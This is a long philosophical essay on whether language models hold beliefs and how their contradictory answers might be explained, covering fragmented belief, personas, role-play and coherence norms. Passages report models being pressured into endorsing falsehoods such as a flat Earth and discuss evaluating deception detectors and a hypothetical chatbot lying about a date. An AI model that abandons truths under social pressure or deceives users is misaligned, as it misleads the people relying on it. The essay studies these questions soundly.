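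It is also unclear what the hidden number represents. A model that judged only how unhealthy patients looked might state higher probabilities of kidney disease for the same patients and be more willing to screen them. To tell whether the number tracks kidney disease or general ill health, researchers would need cases where only one is present, such as a patient who is seriously ill but has healthy kidneys.

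Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They also say that future work should go beyond single decisions to longer tasks, in which an agent would have to gather evidence, change its plans and remember why it had rejected an option. Their branching experiment, in which a model reasons about the same case several times, is a step towards such work.

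Greater ability may not be enough to keep a model's beliefs stable over a longer text. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether models' beliefs stayed the same as the context window filled up. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which every option was correct, so that differences in skill would not distort the result. Size alone did not make models more consistent, though further training on code and mathematics helped.

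### Talking a model out of the obvious

Schwitzgebel's definition of belief* requires a model to keep its view unless it gets new evidence. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested this with propositions that hardly anyone doubts. They define a core belief by how much else depends on it, not by how certain it is. A woman may be certain that she had toast for breakfast, but if she learned she was wrong, she would have little else to revise. If she stopped believing that 2 + 2 = 4, she could no longer trust any counting or measurement.

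The researchers chose five propositions: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They regard the one about Madrid as the least central. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Each conversation began with a false statement, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, which the model rejected. They then pressured the model without offering evidence about Spain. They appealed to friendship, raised general doubts about what the model could know, and used its earlier concessions against it. They counted the model as giving in if it endorsed the false statement or explicitly refused to take a side, but not if it only admitted that it could be wrong.

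Some models, including Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner, quickly accepted that Barcelona was the capital after agreeing that they were the user's friends and that friends trust each other. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o at first denied that the Earth was flat. The researchers then argued that the models relied on scientific authorities they couldn't check, and some of the conversations ended with the model stating outright that the Earth was flat.

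In supplementary notes to an earlier version of their paper, Sokol and colleagues wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had resisted pressure in all five domains. In the revised paper, they say only that some newer models resist for longer and reject some kinds of pressure that worked before. None of the five propositions withstood pressure in every conversation. Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that the five are not core beliefs under the conditions they tested, but they don't conclude that models have no core beliefs.

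Even this careful conclusion may be slightly too strong. The researchers looked for conversations in which a model would give in, and finding one doesn't show how often models give in. The experiment also doesn't show that the models would give up 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as some trivial fact, and a core belief could be much harder to shift than other beliefs without being impossible to shift.

Models differ in how easily people can persuade them. *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that when the small model Llama 3.2-3B changed its stated belief, it did so at the first persuasive message 82.5% of the time. Asking models to state their confidence made them change their stated beliefs sooner. After being trained to resist persuasion, GPT-4o-mini kept its stated beliefs 98.6% of the time, but this training hardly helped Llama models.

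A model that gives in may also have changed only what it says. People sometimes agree with a friend to end an argument, then later act on their original view. After a model has said that the Earth is flat, researchers could ask it in the same conversation for the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney. If it still gives the shortest route on a globe, an observer would predict its choices better by supposing that it believes the Earth is round.

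## How contradictory answers are explained

A model that says the Earth is flat but plans flights around a globe seems to believe the Earth is round. Many contradictions offer no such clue. A chatbot may tell one user that a bridge opened in 1894 and another that it opened in 1907, while nothing else it does favours either year. Some of the explanations philosophers have given for why people contradict themselves also work for language models. A model's two answers might also come from different believers, a possibility that rarely arises with people.

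### One map or an atlas

Philosophers often represent a person's beliefs as a single set of possible worlds, the ones the person hasn't ruled out. The person believes a proposition if it is true in every world in the set. Suppose Sydney believes that the power is out, and that if the power is out, the fridge is off. Both are true in every world in her set, so the fridge is off in all of them. She therefore counts as believing that the fridge is off, whether or not she has thought about it. She also counts as believing everything else that follows from her beliefs.

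Contradictory beliefs are an even bigger problem for the possible-worlds account. A bridge can't have first opened in both 1894 and 1907, so no possible world fits the beliefs of someone who accepts both dates, and their set of worlds is empty. Every proposition is true in all the worlds of an empty set, because the set contains no world in which it is false. The account therefore implies that anyone with contradictory beliefs about one bridge believes every proposition.

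In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis described a muddle in his own beliefs. He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* retells the story and adds some details. Asked which way is north, Lewis points across the street when he is on Nassau Street and along the track when he is on the train. Wherever he is, he thinks you get from the street to the railway by walking at right angles to both.

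Egan thinks it wouldn't help to allow a person's beliefs to form a single inconsistent set, because Lewis doesn't act like someone who thinks Princeton has an impossible layout. It is hard to say how such a person would act, but he might choose directions at random or read up on strange geometries. Lewis acts sensibly in both places, using a different picture of the town in each.

Lewis concluded that his beliefs had been divided into fragments, each consistent within itself and guiding his behaviour only in some situations. Frank Ramsey had compared belief to a map by which we steer, and Seth Yalcin suggests an atlas instead. Lewis's atlas had two maps of Princeton. The street and the railway ran north–south on one and east–west on the other. Because they were parallel on both, that belief guided him everywhere.

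Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who also developed the idea of fragments, both wanted to represent beliefs with possible worlds and without impossible ones. Fragments let them do this because each fragment can be an ordinary set of possible worlds, even if no possible world fits all the fragments together. The idea doesn't depend on possible worlds, though. Someone who accepts Fodor's belief box could use fragments to explain which sentences in the box are used in which situations.

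### What a question brings to mind

People can also fail to use information without contradicting themselves. Egan imagines that Lucille has seen *The Sound of Music*. If someone asks her the name of the youngest von Trapp child, she hesitates and says she doesn't know. If someone asks whether the name was Gretl, she says yes, of course. Both answers depend on the same information, but no single credence explains both, because a high credence that the name was Gretl wouldn't explain her hesitation and a low one wouldn't explain her "yes".

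Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo deal with such cases by listing what a person can use in each situation. They call the list an access table. Lucille's would include these two rows:

| Situation | Information that Lucille can use |
|---|---|
| Someone asks her to name the youngest child | Nothing that settles the name |
| Someone asks her whether the name was Gretl | The name was Gretl |

On this account, it is a mistake to look for a single answer for both rows to the question of what Lucille believed about the name before anyone asked her.

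The situations in an access table have to include what the person is doing as well as the time and place. Stalnaker described a shrewd but inarticulate chess player, whom Egan calls Ron. Ron plays expert chess in the common room while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. He uses good information about strategy when moving pieces and bad information when giving advice, and he does both at the same time and place.

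Fragments must also differ in what evidence reaches them. If everything Lucille learned went into every fragment, the name would have been available for both questions as soon as she saw the film. Egan gives an example from a friend who was watching television when a storm cut off the power to the house. The friend knew that computers need electricity, but decided to check email instead and went upstairs to turn on the computer. One explanation is that the friend used the evidence of the power cut to update beliefs about the television but not those about the computer.

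### Alief

Tamar Gendler has a rival explanation for some of these cases. She uses the word "alief" for automatic reactions such as the fear people feel on a glass walkway over a canyon. They know the glass will hold them, but they still tremble and want to get off. Gendler says the sight of the drop triggers a way of seeing the situation, a feeling and an urge to act, all at once. A fragmentationist could say that these people hold conflicting beliefs in separate fragments, one that they are safe and another that they are in danger. Gendler says they believe they are safe but have an alief that conflicts with this belief.

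Her account fits the walkway case, where the fear persists whatever the evidence and does little except make people want to leave. It fits the power cut case less well. Egan points out that going upstairs to read email was a deliberate action with a goal, not a reflex. We would normally explain it by saying that the friend thought the computer would work. Lewis's directions are similar, since he could use either map to plan a long walk.

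Some of a chatbot's habits are closer to aliefs than to beliefs, although we needn't suppose it feels anything. If it says yes to nearly every question that begins "Is it true that", its answers depend on the wording and have no further consequences. But if it says the bridge opened in 1907 and then works out the bridge's age from that year, it is using the date as Lewis used his maps.

### Too many fragments

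Elga and Rayo acknowledge that if the situations in an access table are specific enough, the table becomes a mere list of what the person does. Any behaviour would then fit some set of fragments, so saying that someone has fragmented beliefs would explain nothing. Dennett makes a similar point about the picture made of dots, where a rule with a separate exception for every dot is no shorter than a list of the dots.

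Egan thinks limits on fragments are urgently needed but leaves open what they should be. Joseph Bendana and Eric Mandelbaum want fragments to correspond to how a mind stores information. Elga and Rayo rely on general standards for good interpretation, such as simplicity. Researchers can apply either limit to a language model because they can look inside it and ask it as many questions as they like.

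Suppose researchers ask a chatbot 40 questions about the bridge, and 20 answers fit 1894 and 20 fit 1907. They could account for every answer by positing a separate fragment for each, but they couldn't predict the next one. To explain the answers with only two fragments, they have to say which questions go with which year. Perhaps the chatbot gives 1894 when the question is about railways and 1907 when it is about the town, because its training text included a railway history and a town guide that disagreed. The researchers could work out this rule from half the questions and test it on the rest. If the rule held, and the chatbot gave ages for the bridge that matched whichever year it was using, the two-fragment account would have some explanatory value.

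Fragments explain much less when a chatbot gives both years in reply to exactly the same words, because the situations don't differ in any way that could have called up different maps. Random sampling could produce both answers.

The reversal curse is a well-known case in which the form of the question mattered. In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but usually failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Models they trained on made-up facts had the same trouble, but a model could use such a fact in either direction if it was in the context window. Later researchers greatly reduced the problem by also training models on text in reverse order, so it isn't an unavoidable feature of language models.

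A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is rather like Lucille. It has information that it can use to answer one question but not the other, and it needn't believe anything false. The comparison isn't perfect, since Lucille recognises the answer as soon as she hears it. To find out whether a model does the same, researchers could ask it whether Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother. A model that answered yes, and answered no to similar questions about other women, would have the information but be unable to retrieve it when given only the mother's name.

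Slocum and colleagues' model with the false law of gravity looks more like Ron. A fragmentationist would say that it had one view for calculating and another for checking a text, while Schwitzgebel would call it an in-between case. Egan wonders how different these descriptions are, because a full description of an in-between case would also have to say which behaviour goes with which situation. The main difference is that each fragment has to be internally consistent, whereas an in-between believer can have a mixture that doesn't divide into consistent parts.

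### Weights, hardware and conversations

Egan also asks how fragmented a single believer could be. If one set of beliefs controlled a body by day and a completely different set controlled it at night, we might say that two people were taking turns. This question is practical for language models, because many conversations run on the same weights and have no access to each other.

Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix "quasi-" leaves open whether they have real minds. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe his criteria for identifying these quasi-agents. Among other requirements, a candidate should process what the user types and last through the conversation, and its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent.

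The model, meaning the architecture and weights, meets these requirements poorly. Chalmers points out that it is an abstract object, like a mathematical function, and doesn't change as a conversation goes on. It also produces very different behaviour in different contexts. A particular piece of hardware also meets them poorly, because servers in New York, Texas and California may process successive messages in one conversation while each handles many other conversations.

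That leaves the instance, which is the model as it runs on one particular text. If the instance is the believer, then when a chatbot gives different years for the same event in two conversations, two believers have disagreed and neither has contradicted itself. Chalmers prefers a slightly different answer, that we are talking to the whole thread, because companies sometimes switch models partway through a conversation and the thread continues.

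Beckmann and Butlin think that such a switch would replace one mind with another, because a model saves some of its results as it processes each token and can use them later, as well as the text. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token can draw on 64,000 connections to earlier results (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens). Some of these results seem to include plans. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a component for "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the new line, which ended in "rabbit". If another model took over after the line's first words, "His hunger", it would have the text but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit".

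Jonathan Birch doubts that any believer lasts through a conversation, because he thinks that only the text and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. The software can discard the saved results and rebuild them from the text and the weights, as it often does when a conversation moves between servers, and Birch could cite this in reply. But the rebuilt results include the plan for "rabbit" as long as the model is the same. An instance therefore includes more than its text, even if someone with the text and the weights could recover all of it.

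Treating each instance of a model as a separate believer removes contradictions between conversations, perhaps too easily. When two people disagree about a date, we expect to find that they read different books or reasoned differently. But two instances asked about the same bridge in different words have the same weights and almost the same evidence. Counting them as two believers doesn't explain why they disagree, so we still need to know how the wording or sampling led to different answers.

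### Personas

A persona is a character, with its own manner and outlook, that a model produces in some contexts. If personas have beliefs, one conversation can contain more than one believer.

Beckmann and Butlin think that recent experiments make this plausible. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 characters, such as an analyst, a ghost and a bohemian, and recorded the models' activations as they answered questions in character. A few directions accounted for most of the variation. Four directions accounted for 70% of it in Gemma 2 27B, while it took 19 to account for the same share in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important direction ran from characters similar to the usual helpful assistant, such as a librarian, to characters such as a demon or a nomad.

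A model can move along this direction during a conversation. Chalmers often gets emails from people who believe they have brought out a conscious being in a chatbot, which he calls Aura. When Lu and colleagues steadily encouraged a model to talk about its own experience, its activations drifted away from the assistant and it began to talk like Aura. In an experiment they describe as preliminary, Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation of this kind and asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the results the model had saved from its own earlier replies back towards the assistant by about 15%, without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times.

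Here a model gives contradictory answers about what it is, and its persona explains which answer it gives. Personas may affect more than a model's words. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction separating what a model represents as true from what it represents as false depends on the persona. If so, the assistant and Aura may differ in what they take to be true.

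Beckmann and Butlin consider two ways of counting personas as minds. On the first, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so the assistant's mind ends when Aura's begins. One objection is that Aura's mind would begin with access to everything the assistant had already worked out. They compare this with Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed greatly after an iron rod went through his head. He kept his memories, and people generally think of him as one man who changed. It seems equally natural to say that one instance changed its character and some of its beliefs.

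On the second view, a persona is one mind wherever it appears, so everyone who brings out Aura in a given model is talking to the same Aura. If one user gives Aura a credible report of some recent event and another gives it a credible report of the opposite, that single mind would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin answer that such a mind would have many separate branches, whose beliefs could differ because their experiences differ, just as a person's beliefs change with experience over time. This is a fair defence of the idea that Aura is one mind. But to predict what Aura will say about the event, we would still have to know which branch we were talking to, so the beliefs that explain its answer belong to the instance.

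### Role-play and twenty questions

Shanahan and two colleagues suggested in 2023 that a chatbot is always playing a part. On their account, a model can produce a vast range of characters, and it continues each conversation as a suitable character would. If a railway enthusiast and a tourist ask a chatbot the same question and it gives them different years, it may be playing a different character for each. It would then be a mistake to ask which answer is the model's own view, just as it would be to infer an actor's politics from his lines.

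A chatbot is more like an actor who improvises, because nobody writes its lines in advance. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan notes that a Google search didn't find many of the striking phrases that models had produced in his conversations with them. He adds that if those words don't belong to the models, it isn't clear whose they are.

Developers also train chatbots to be a particular kind of assistant, which makes that character much more likely than the others. A chatbot normally stays in it unless someone works to change it. Beckmann and Butlin therefore distinguish stable personas, which a model returns to, from the roles it plays on top of them. An assistant asked to play Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model that has taken on his character more deeply does not. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe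 What They Say?* describes a similar difference in what models represent as true. Asking a model to play a historical figure left its representations of truth mostly unchanged, even when the performance was convincing, but training that gave a model a generally malicious character changed them more. So the role-play account works well for a chatbot asked to be Charles Darwin but is less convincing for one that answers two plain questions about a bridge as itself.

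Shanahan and his colleagues illustrated their account with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. They suggested that a chatbot which claims to have thought of an object hasn't settled on one. It gives answers that are consistent with each other, and when the other player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object.

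Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They gave a model ten numbers, or ten things such as animals, and told it to choose one in secret. Another model then asked the questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the first model in the copy which item it had chosen, so they could check its choice repeatedly without affecting the game.

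GPT-4o changed the item it named at 43% of turns in the games with numbers and at 23% in the other games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed at every turn with numbers but at only 12% of turns with the other items. Nearly every game included at least one change. Luo and colleagues had set the temperature to zero for GPT-4o, so random sampling is unlikely to explain its changes. Although GPT-4o did not keep a single item in mind, the model that checked the games found no contradictions among GPT-4o's answers in either kind of game.

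The researchers call the changing choice an unstable internal belief, but the model may never have made a choice. A person who said "I've got one" without thinking of anything could play the same way, and would name something different each time a friend asked. That person would have lied about having chosen, but wouldn't have contradictory beliefs about the number, because there would be no number. The models did better when the researchers put the chosen item in the context window. By contrast, Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit" lasted without being written down, though only for a few words. These are also old models, and newer ones may be better at keeping a secret choice.

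Luo and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to play the game with numbers. At first it changed its choice at 37% of turns and contradicted itself in every game. One kind of training penalised any shift in the probabilities it gave to the ten numbers. This cut the changes to 14% of turns, but the model still contradicted itself in every game. Another kind trained it on the replies in which it named its choice. It still changed its choice at 32% of turns, but contradicted itself in only 14% of games. A model can therefore keep naming the same number without using that number to answer questions. If the number were a belief in Cummins's sense, it would have been available as a premise for those answers.

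### The same patient, reasoned about five times

Smolin and Wilder studied how instances differ when, unlike in the game, there is something for a model to be right about. They took 30 cases from each of their three domains. For each case, they had a model write five separate pieces of reasoning, without asking it to settle on a probability. They then continued from each piece five times, asking for a probability each time. This gave 750 answers (30 × 5 × 5) per domain from each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

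Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning tended to be similar, and the reasoning accounted for about half of the variance among the answers to a case. For example, suppose that the average answers after different pieces of reasoning about one patient typically differ from the patient's overall average by 10 percentage points, and that answers after the same piece of reasoning typically differ from their own average by 10 points. The two variances are 10² = 100 each, so the reasoning accounts for 100 of the total of 200, or half.

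In another version, Smolin and Wilder had the models write 20 pieces of reasoning about each case and asked all 16 questions after each piece. They used some of a model's answers to predict the others. The predictions were usually better, sometimes much better, when all the answers followed the same piece of reasoning. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers that followed another. The weights seem to give every instance a similar starting view of a case, and each instance then moves away from it as it reasons.

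Smolin and Wilder conclude that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish what an instance believes from what the model believes. This seems right, and it explains why two instances can disagree, which the claim that they are simply two believers did not. They can disagree because they have reasoned differently, as people do. But this doesn't force us to count them as separate believers. A doctor who thought about the same patient on five mornings might reach five slightly different conclusions, and we would say that she had changed her mind. But she could remember on Friday what she thought on Monday, whereas no instance in the experiment had access to another's reasoning.

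The figure of one half also doesn't measure how far apart the answers were, because it is only a share of the variation among answers about the same case. If every answer about a patient fell between 28% and 32%, half of that small variation could still depend on the reasoning. The result comes from two models, neither of them among the strongest that Smolin and Wilder tested.

### When a contradiction might be a lie

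A chatbot might also contradict itself because one of its answers is insincere. Researchers who look for lies in models often compare what a model says in a neutral conversation with what it says when it has a reason to mislead, and count the second answer as a lie if the two conflict. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this method is much less reliable than it looks.

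A model may contradict itself because it is playing a part. In an example from MASK, a test of honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident when the President arrives and asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, and also wrote that it had snapped to attention and that its face betrayed nothing. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but it reads like fiction, and a novelist isn't being dishonest by writing a character who lies.

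Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see instructions like those in MASK in real use. The Gemini models rated most groups of MASK instructions as much less plausible than ones written by real users. When asked what job the person who wrote the instructions probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that they were an AI safety researcher. This makes it hard to say that the model was trying to get anyone to believe something false. It doesn't prove that the model regarded the scene as fiction while writing, since the question may have prompted the suspicion.

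A model may also give contradictory answers because its instructions have changed what it believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and it was very hard to get it to say otherwise without convincing evidence or something close to a trick for getting round its training. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, so it doesn't seem to have been merely obeying. They suggest that Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen. If so, its answers in different conversations can conflict without any of them being a lie.

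A model's answers about its identity may be unusually easy to change, because it has little evidence about which model it is apart from its instructions. A claim in the instructions about when a bridge opened would have to compete with what the model learned in training. Slocum and colleagues' prompted models often abandoned such claims when challenged.

Researchers need to know why a model gives a false answer to establish that it is lying. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Similarly, a chatbot that gives 1907 to deceive the user should stop when it learns that the user has already seen the plaque on the bridge,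 while one that gives 1907 out of habit probably won't.

### Telling the explanations apart

No single pair of answers is enough to choose between these explanations, and more than one may be true of the same model. For example, an instance could have fragmented beliefs and also express them imprecisely. But the explanations predict different results when researchers ask more questions, offer the model choices or look inside it. The table applies them to a chatbot that has said both that a bridge opened in 1894 and that it opened in 1907.

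| Diagnosis | What is going on | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| No belief | The chatbot has no view about the bridge and produces likely text. | The form of the question predicts the answer, and the chatbot doesn't use either year to work out anything else. |
| In-between belief | The chatbot has some of the dispositions of someone who believes 1894 and lacks others. | The mixture is stable, but its answers and choices don't divide into groups that are each consistent. |
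| Noisy expression | The chatbot has one degree of belief and expresses it imperfectly. | Answers to the same question vary around a steady average, and that average predicts its bets and other choices. |
| Fragments | The chatbot has two bodies of information, each consistent, and uses them in different situations. | The topic or task predicts the year even for new questions, and the chatbot's other answers fit whichever year it is using. |
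| Several believers | Different instances or personas have different beliefs. | Answers agree within an instance or persona and differ between them, and the difference follows from their reasoning, their evidence or a change in what they represent as true. |
| Insincerity | The chatbot believes one year and states the other. | It gives the false year when this would serve a goal and stops when the user can't be fooled, while its internal states and its own choices still fit the true year. |

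## Whether an AI system ought to be consistent

A chatbot that gives two opening dates for one bridge may have fragmented beliefs, express one belief unreliably or have no view about the bridge. Finding out which wouldn't settle whether it has done anything wrong. We think people who contradict themselves have made some sort of mistake, because people's beliefs ought to fit together. Philosophers call such a requirement a coherence norm. The simplest one is not to believe both a proposition and its negation.

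Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational, because she breaks norms of rationality that apply to her. A toaster is arational, because those norms don't apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues call a system rational only if its behaviour comes from beliefs and other internal states that fit together properly, which is more demanding than the sense in which people sometimes call a machine rational just because it works well. A chatbot that contradicts itself could be either irrational or arational.

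### Incoherent text and a coherent world

Hofweber and colleagues think the answer depends on how developers trained the model. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A pre-trained model is supposed to capture its training text.
2. That text comes from the internet and many other sources, and it is full of contradictions.
3. So the model has no reason to be coherent, and coherence might even make it worse at its task.
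4. People learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, so their beliefs ought to be coherent.
5. A model that developers have fine-tuned for truthfulness aims at the truth too. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so the coherence norm applies to this model as it does to people.

The last step relies on their view that truth is the norm of belief.

Training on incoherent text does not necessarily make a model incoherent, because the model can represent a disagreement as probabilities. If 60% of texts say that a bridge opened in 1894 and 40% say 1907, a good pre-trained model will assign the two years probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4, which are coherent. But the model may be inconsistent if the texts that disagree also use different words. For example, if railway histories say 1894 and town guides say 1907, the model may strongly favour a different year depending on how the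 question is worded.

Models also don't simply reproduce contradictory text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with the correct solution and once with an error. Each model's score was the probability it gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every erroneous solution that could have appeared with the problem. A model that merely reproduced its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59.0%, though smaller ones scored below 50%. When the errors all came from one false rule, all of these models scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. The false solutions were slightly shorter, which explains most of the shortfall from 50%.

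These models are tiny compared with any chatbot, and their preference for truth was modest. Still, the result suggests that learning from contradictory text can slightly favour the truth even without fine-tuning, at least when the errors are scattered. It usually doesn't when the falsehood is self-consistent.

The contrast with people is also weaker than it seems. People learn most of what they know about history and distant places from books and from each other, and these sources disagree. Hofweber and colleagues answer that even when our evidence conflicts, it is evidence about a consistent world. But most of a model's training text is about that same world. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sees this as a reason for optimism. Queloz (2025) quotes him as saying that there is a "relatively simple web of truth" in the world and that lies don't fit into it. If he is right, a model could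 find the coherent world behind the incoherent text, much as a historian does. People and pre-trained models must then differ in their goals, since people want to know about the bridge and a pre-trained model only has to predict what texts say about it.

The argument depends mostly on its last step, which supports less than it first appears to. Suppose a bridge opened in 1894, and a chatbot believes both that it did and that it didn't. The aim of truth gives the chatbot a reason to drop the false belief, but not to drop whichever belief is easier to drop. If it dropped the true one, it would be consistent but worse off. The fault therefore seems to lie in the false belief, not in the combination. Philosophers disagree about whether coherence norms are independent requirements or follow from others, such as the requirement to respond properly to reasons. Either way, coherence is useful in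 practice because anyone can spot a contradiction without knowing which half is false.

Even if the norm applies to a chatbot, researchers can't easily tell whether a contradiction breaks it. Developers fine-tuned the chatbot for truthfulness, but they first trained it on incoherent text, so it may contradict itself because it learned that text well. To find out, researchers would need to train a model on text with a known amount of contradiction. Hofweber and colleagues report early work of this kind, in which a model's probabilities seemed to track how incoherent its training text was. They take this as a sign that rational norms have some effect on the model, but it could equally be a sign that the model had learned its text.

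### From yes and no to a credence

Coherence norms also apply to credences, but a language model's probabilities are for tokens, and a credence is for a proposition. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two with what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. A researcher asks the model "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to yes, such as "yeah" or "I couldn't agree more". This total is as(p). The total for replies that amount to no is ds(p). The model's credence in p is then:

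cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose p is the proposition that the bridge opened before 1900. The model gives a probability of 0.65 to assenting, 0.20 to dissenting and 0.15 to evasive replies, such as saying it can't discuss the matter. Its credence in p is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.20), or about 0.76. Using 0.65 would understate the model's confidence, because 0.15 of the probability goes to replies that have nothing to do with the bridge.

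Hofweber and colleagues leave phrases like "I am quite sure" out of their measure of a model's credence. Counting them would partly assume that a model's expressions of confidence match its credence, which is a separate question. They also suggest that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" alone give a fair approximation. Pal and colleagues similarly compared the letters T and F to find a model's credence that a patient was diabetic.

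The definition doesn't guarantee that a model's credences are coherent. Suppose the researcher now asks whether it is the case that the bridge did *not* open before 1900, and the same calculation gives 0.40. The two credences should add up to 1, but they add up to about 1.16. The model might have muddled beliefs about the bridge, or just a tendency to say yes. The researcher could check by asking about other bridges and seeing whether the totals are too high by a similar amount.

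### A certain loss

The traditional argument against such credences uses the kind of bet that measures credence. Someone with these two credences should pay 76 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if p is true, and 40 cents for one that pays a dollar if p is false. The two tickets together cost $1.16, and exactly one will pay out, so the buyer loses 16 cents whatever happens. If the credences added up to less than 1, a bookmaker could instead buy both tickets from this person, who would then be certain to lose money.

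A chatbot that answers questions about bridges never buys a ticket, so it is unclear why this should matter to it. One answer is that the bet only reveals an existing mistake. The two tickets together are worth exactly a dollar, so anyone who would pay $1.16 for them has valued the same thing in two different ways. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes that the chatbot's credences determine which prices it should accept, which is doubtful for a system that values nothing.

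The argument has more force for agents whose decisions have costs. Suppose a company lets an agent buy insurance for a shipment. The agent spends $760 on a policy that pays $1,000 if the shipment is late, and $400 on another that pays $1,000 if it is on time. The company has spent $1,160 to get back $1,000, so it loses $160 whether or not the shipment is late, even if nobody calls the purchases bets.

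Hofweber and colleagues argue from accuracy rather than betting. If a system aims at the truth, its credence should be close to 1 in a true proposition and close to 0 in a false one. The Brier score measures error by adding up the squared differences between the system's credences and these values, so a lower score is better. If p is true, credences of 0.76 in p and 0.40 in not-p score (1 − 0.76)² + (0 − 0.40)², or about 0.218.

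| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.218 | 0.938 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.205 | 0.925 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.620 | 0.020 |

The credences in the middle row add up to 1, and they score better than those in the top row whether p is true or false. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that for any set of credences that breaks the rules of probability, there is a coherent set that scores better whatever turns out to be true. A system that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to be coherent even if it never bets.

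The table also shows that this reason is weak in this case, since becoming coherent improves the score by only about 0.013. The credences in the bottom row are also coherent, but if p is true they score far worse than the incoherent ones. So a developer who wants accurate answers should care much more about which coherent credences a model has than about whether its credences are coherent.

The Minimal Assent Connection also fails for a model that lies, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. If a chatbot believes that a bridge opened in 1894 but wants the user to think it opened in 1907, it may assign a probability of 0.95 to assenting when asked whether the year was 1907. The formula then attributes to the chatbot a high credence in something it thinks is false. A careful liar would also deny that the bridge opened in any other year, so its apparent credences could be coherent. Detecting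 the lie would take other evidence, such as the model's internal states.

### A hundred claims at 99 per cent

Aiming at the truth can even be a reason to have inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a historian writes a book with 100 independent claims. She has checked each one and is 99% confident in it. In the preface she writes that the book no doubt contains a mistake. She seems right to believe both the preface and each claim in the book, but these beliefs can't all be true. This is called the preface paradox, which the logician David Makinson first described in 1965.

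The probability that all 100 claims are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so she should be about 63% confident that at least one is false. These credences are coherent, but her full beliefs conflict. She could make her beliefs consistent by giving up some of her claims, but nearly all of them are true, so this would be a bad choice if she wants to believe truths and avoid falsehoods.

A chatbot that answers questions on thousands of subjects is in a similar position. Its developers know that some of its answers are wrong, and a chatbot that says so is describing itself accurately. But this doesn't justify giving two dates for a bridge. If *n* claims can't all be true, coherent credences in them can average at most 1 − 1/*n*. That limit is about 0.99 for the historian's 100 claims and her preface, but only 0.5 for two claims, so nobody can have good reason to be confident of both 1894 and 1907.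 The preface paradox therefore counts against requiring all of a system's beliefs to be consistent together, but not against forbidding plain contradictions.

Limits on computation also count against requiring full consistency. One way to check a set of beliefs for consistency is to go through every combination of true and false, and 138 independent propositions have 2¹³⁸ combinations, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated that a computer that checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton wouldn't finish in 20 billion years. Faster methods exist for many cases, but checking consistency is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Cherniak concluded that a rational agent has to make some of the inferences that follow from its beliefs and remove some of the inconsistencies, but not all of them.

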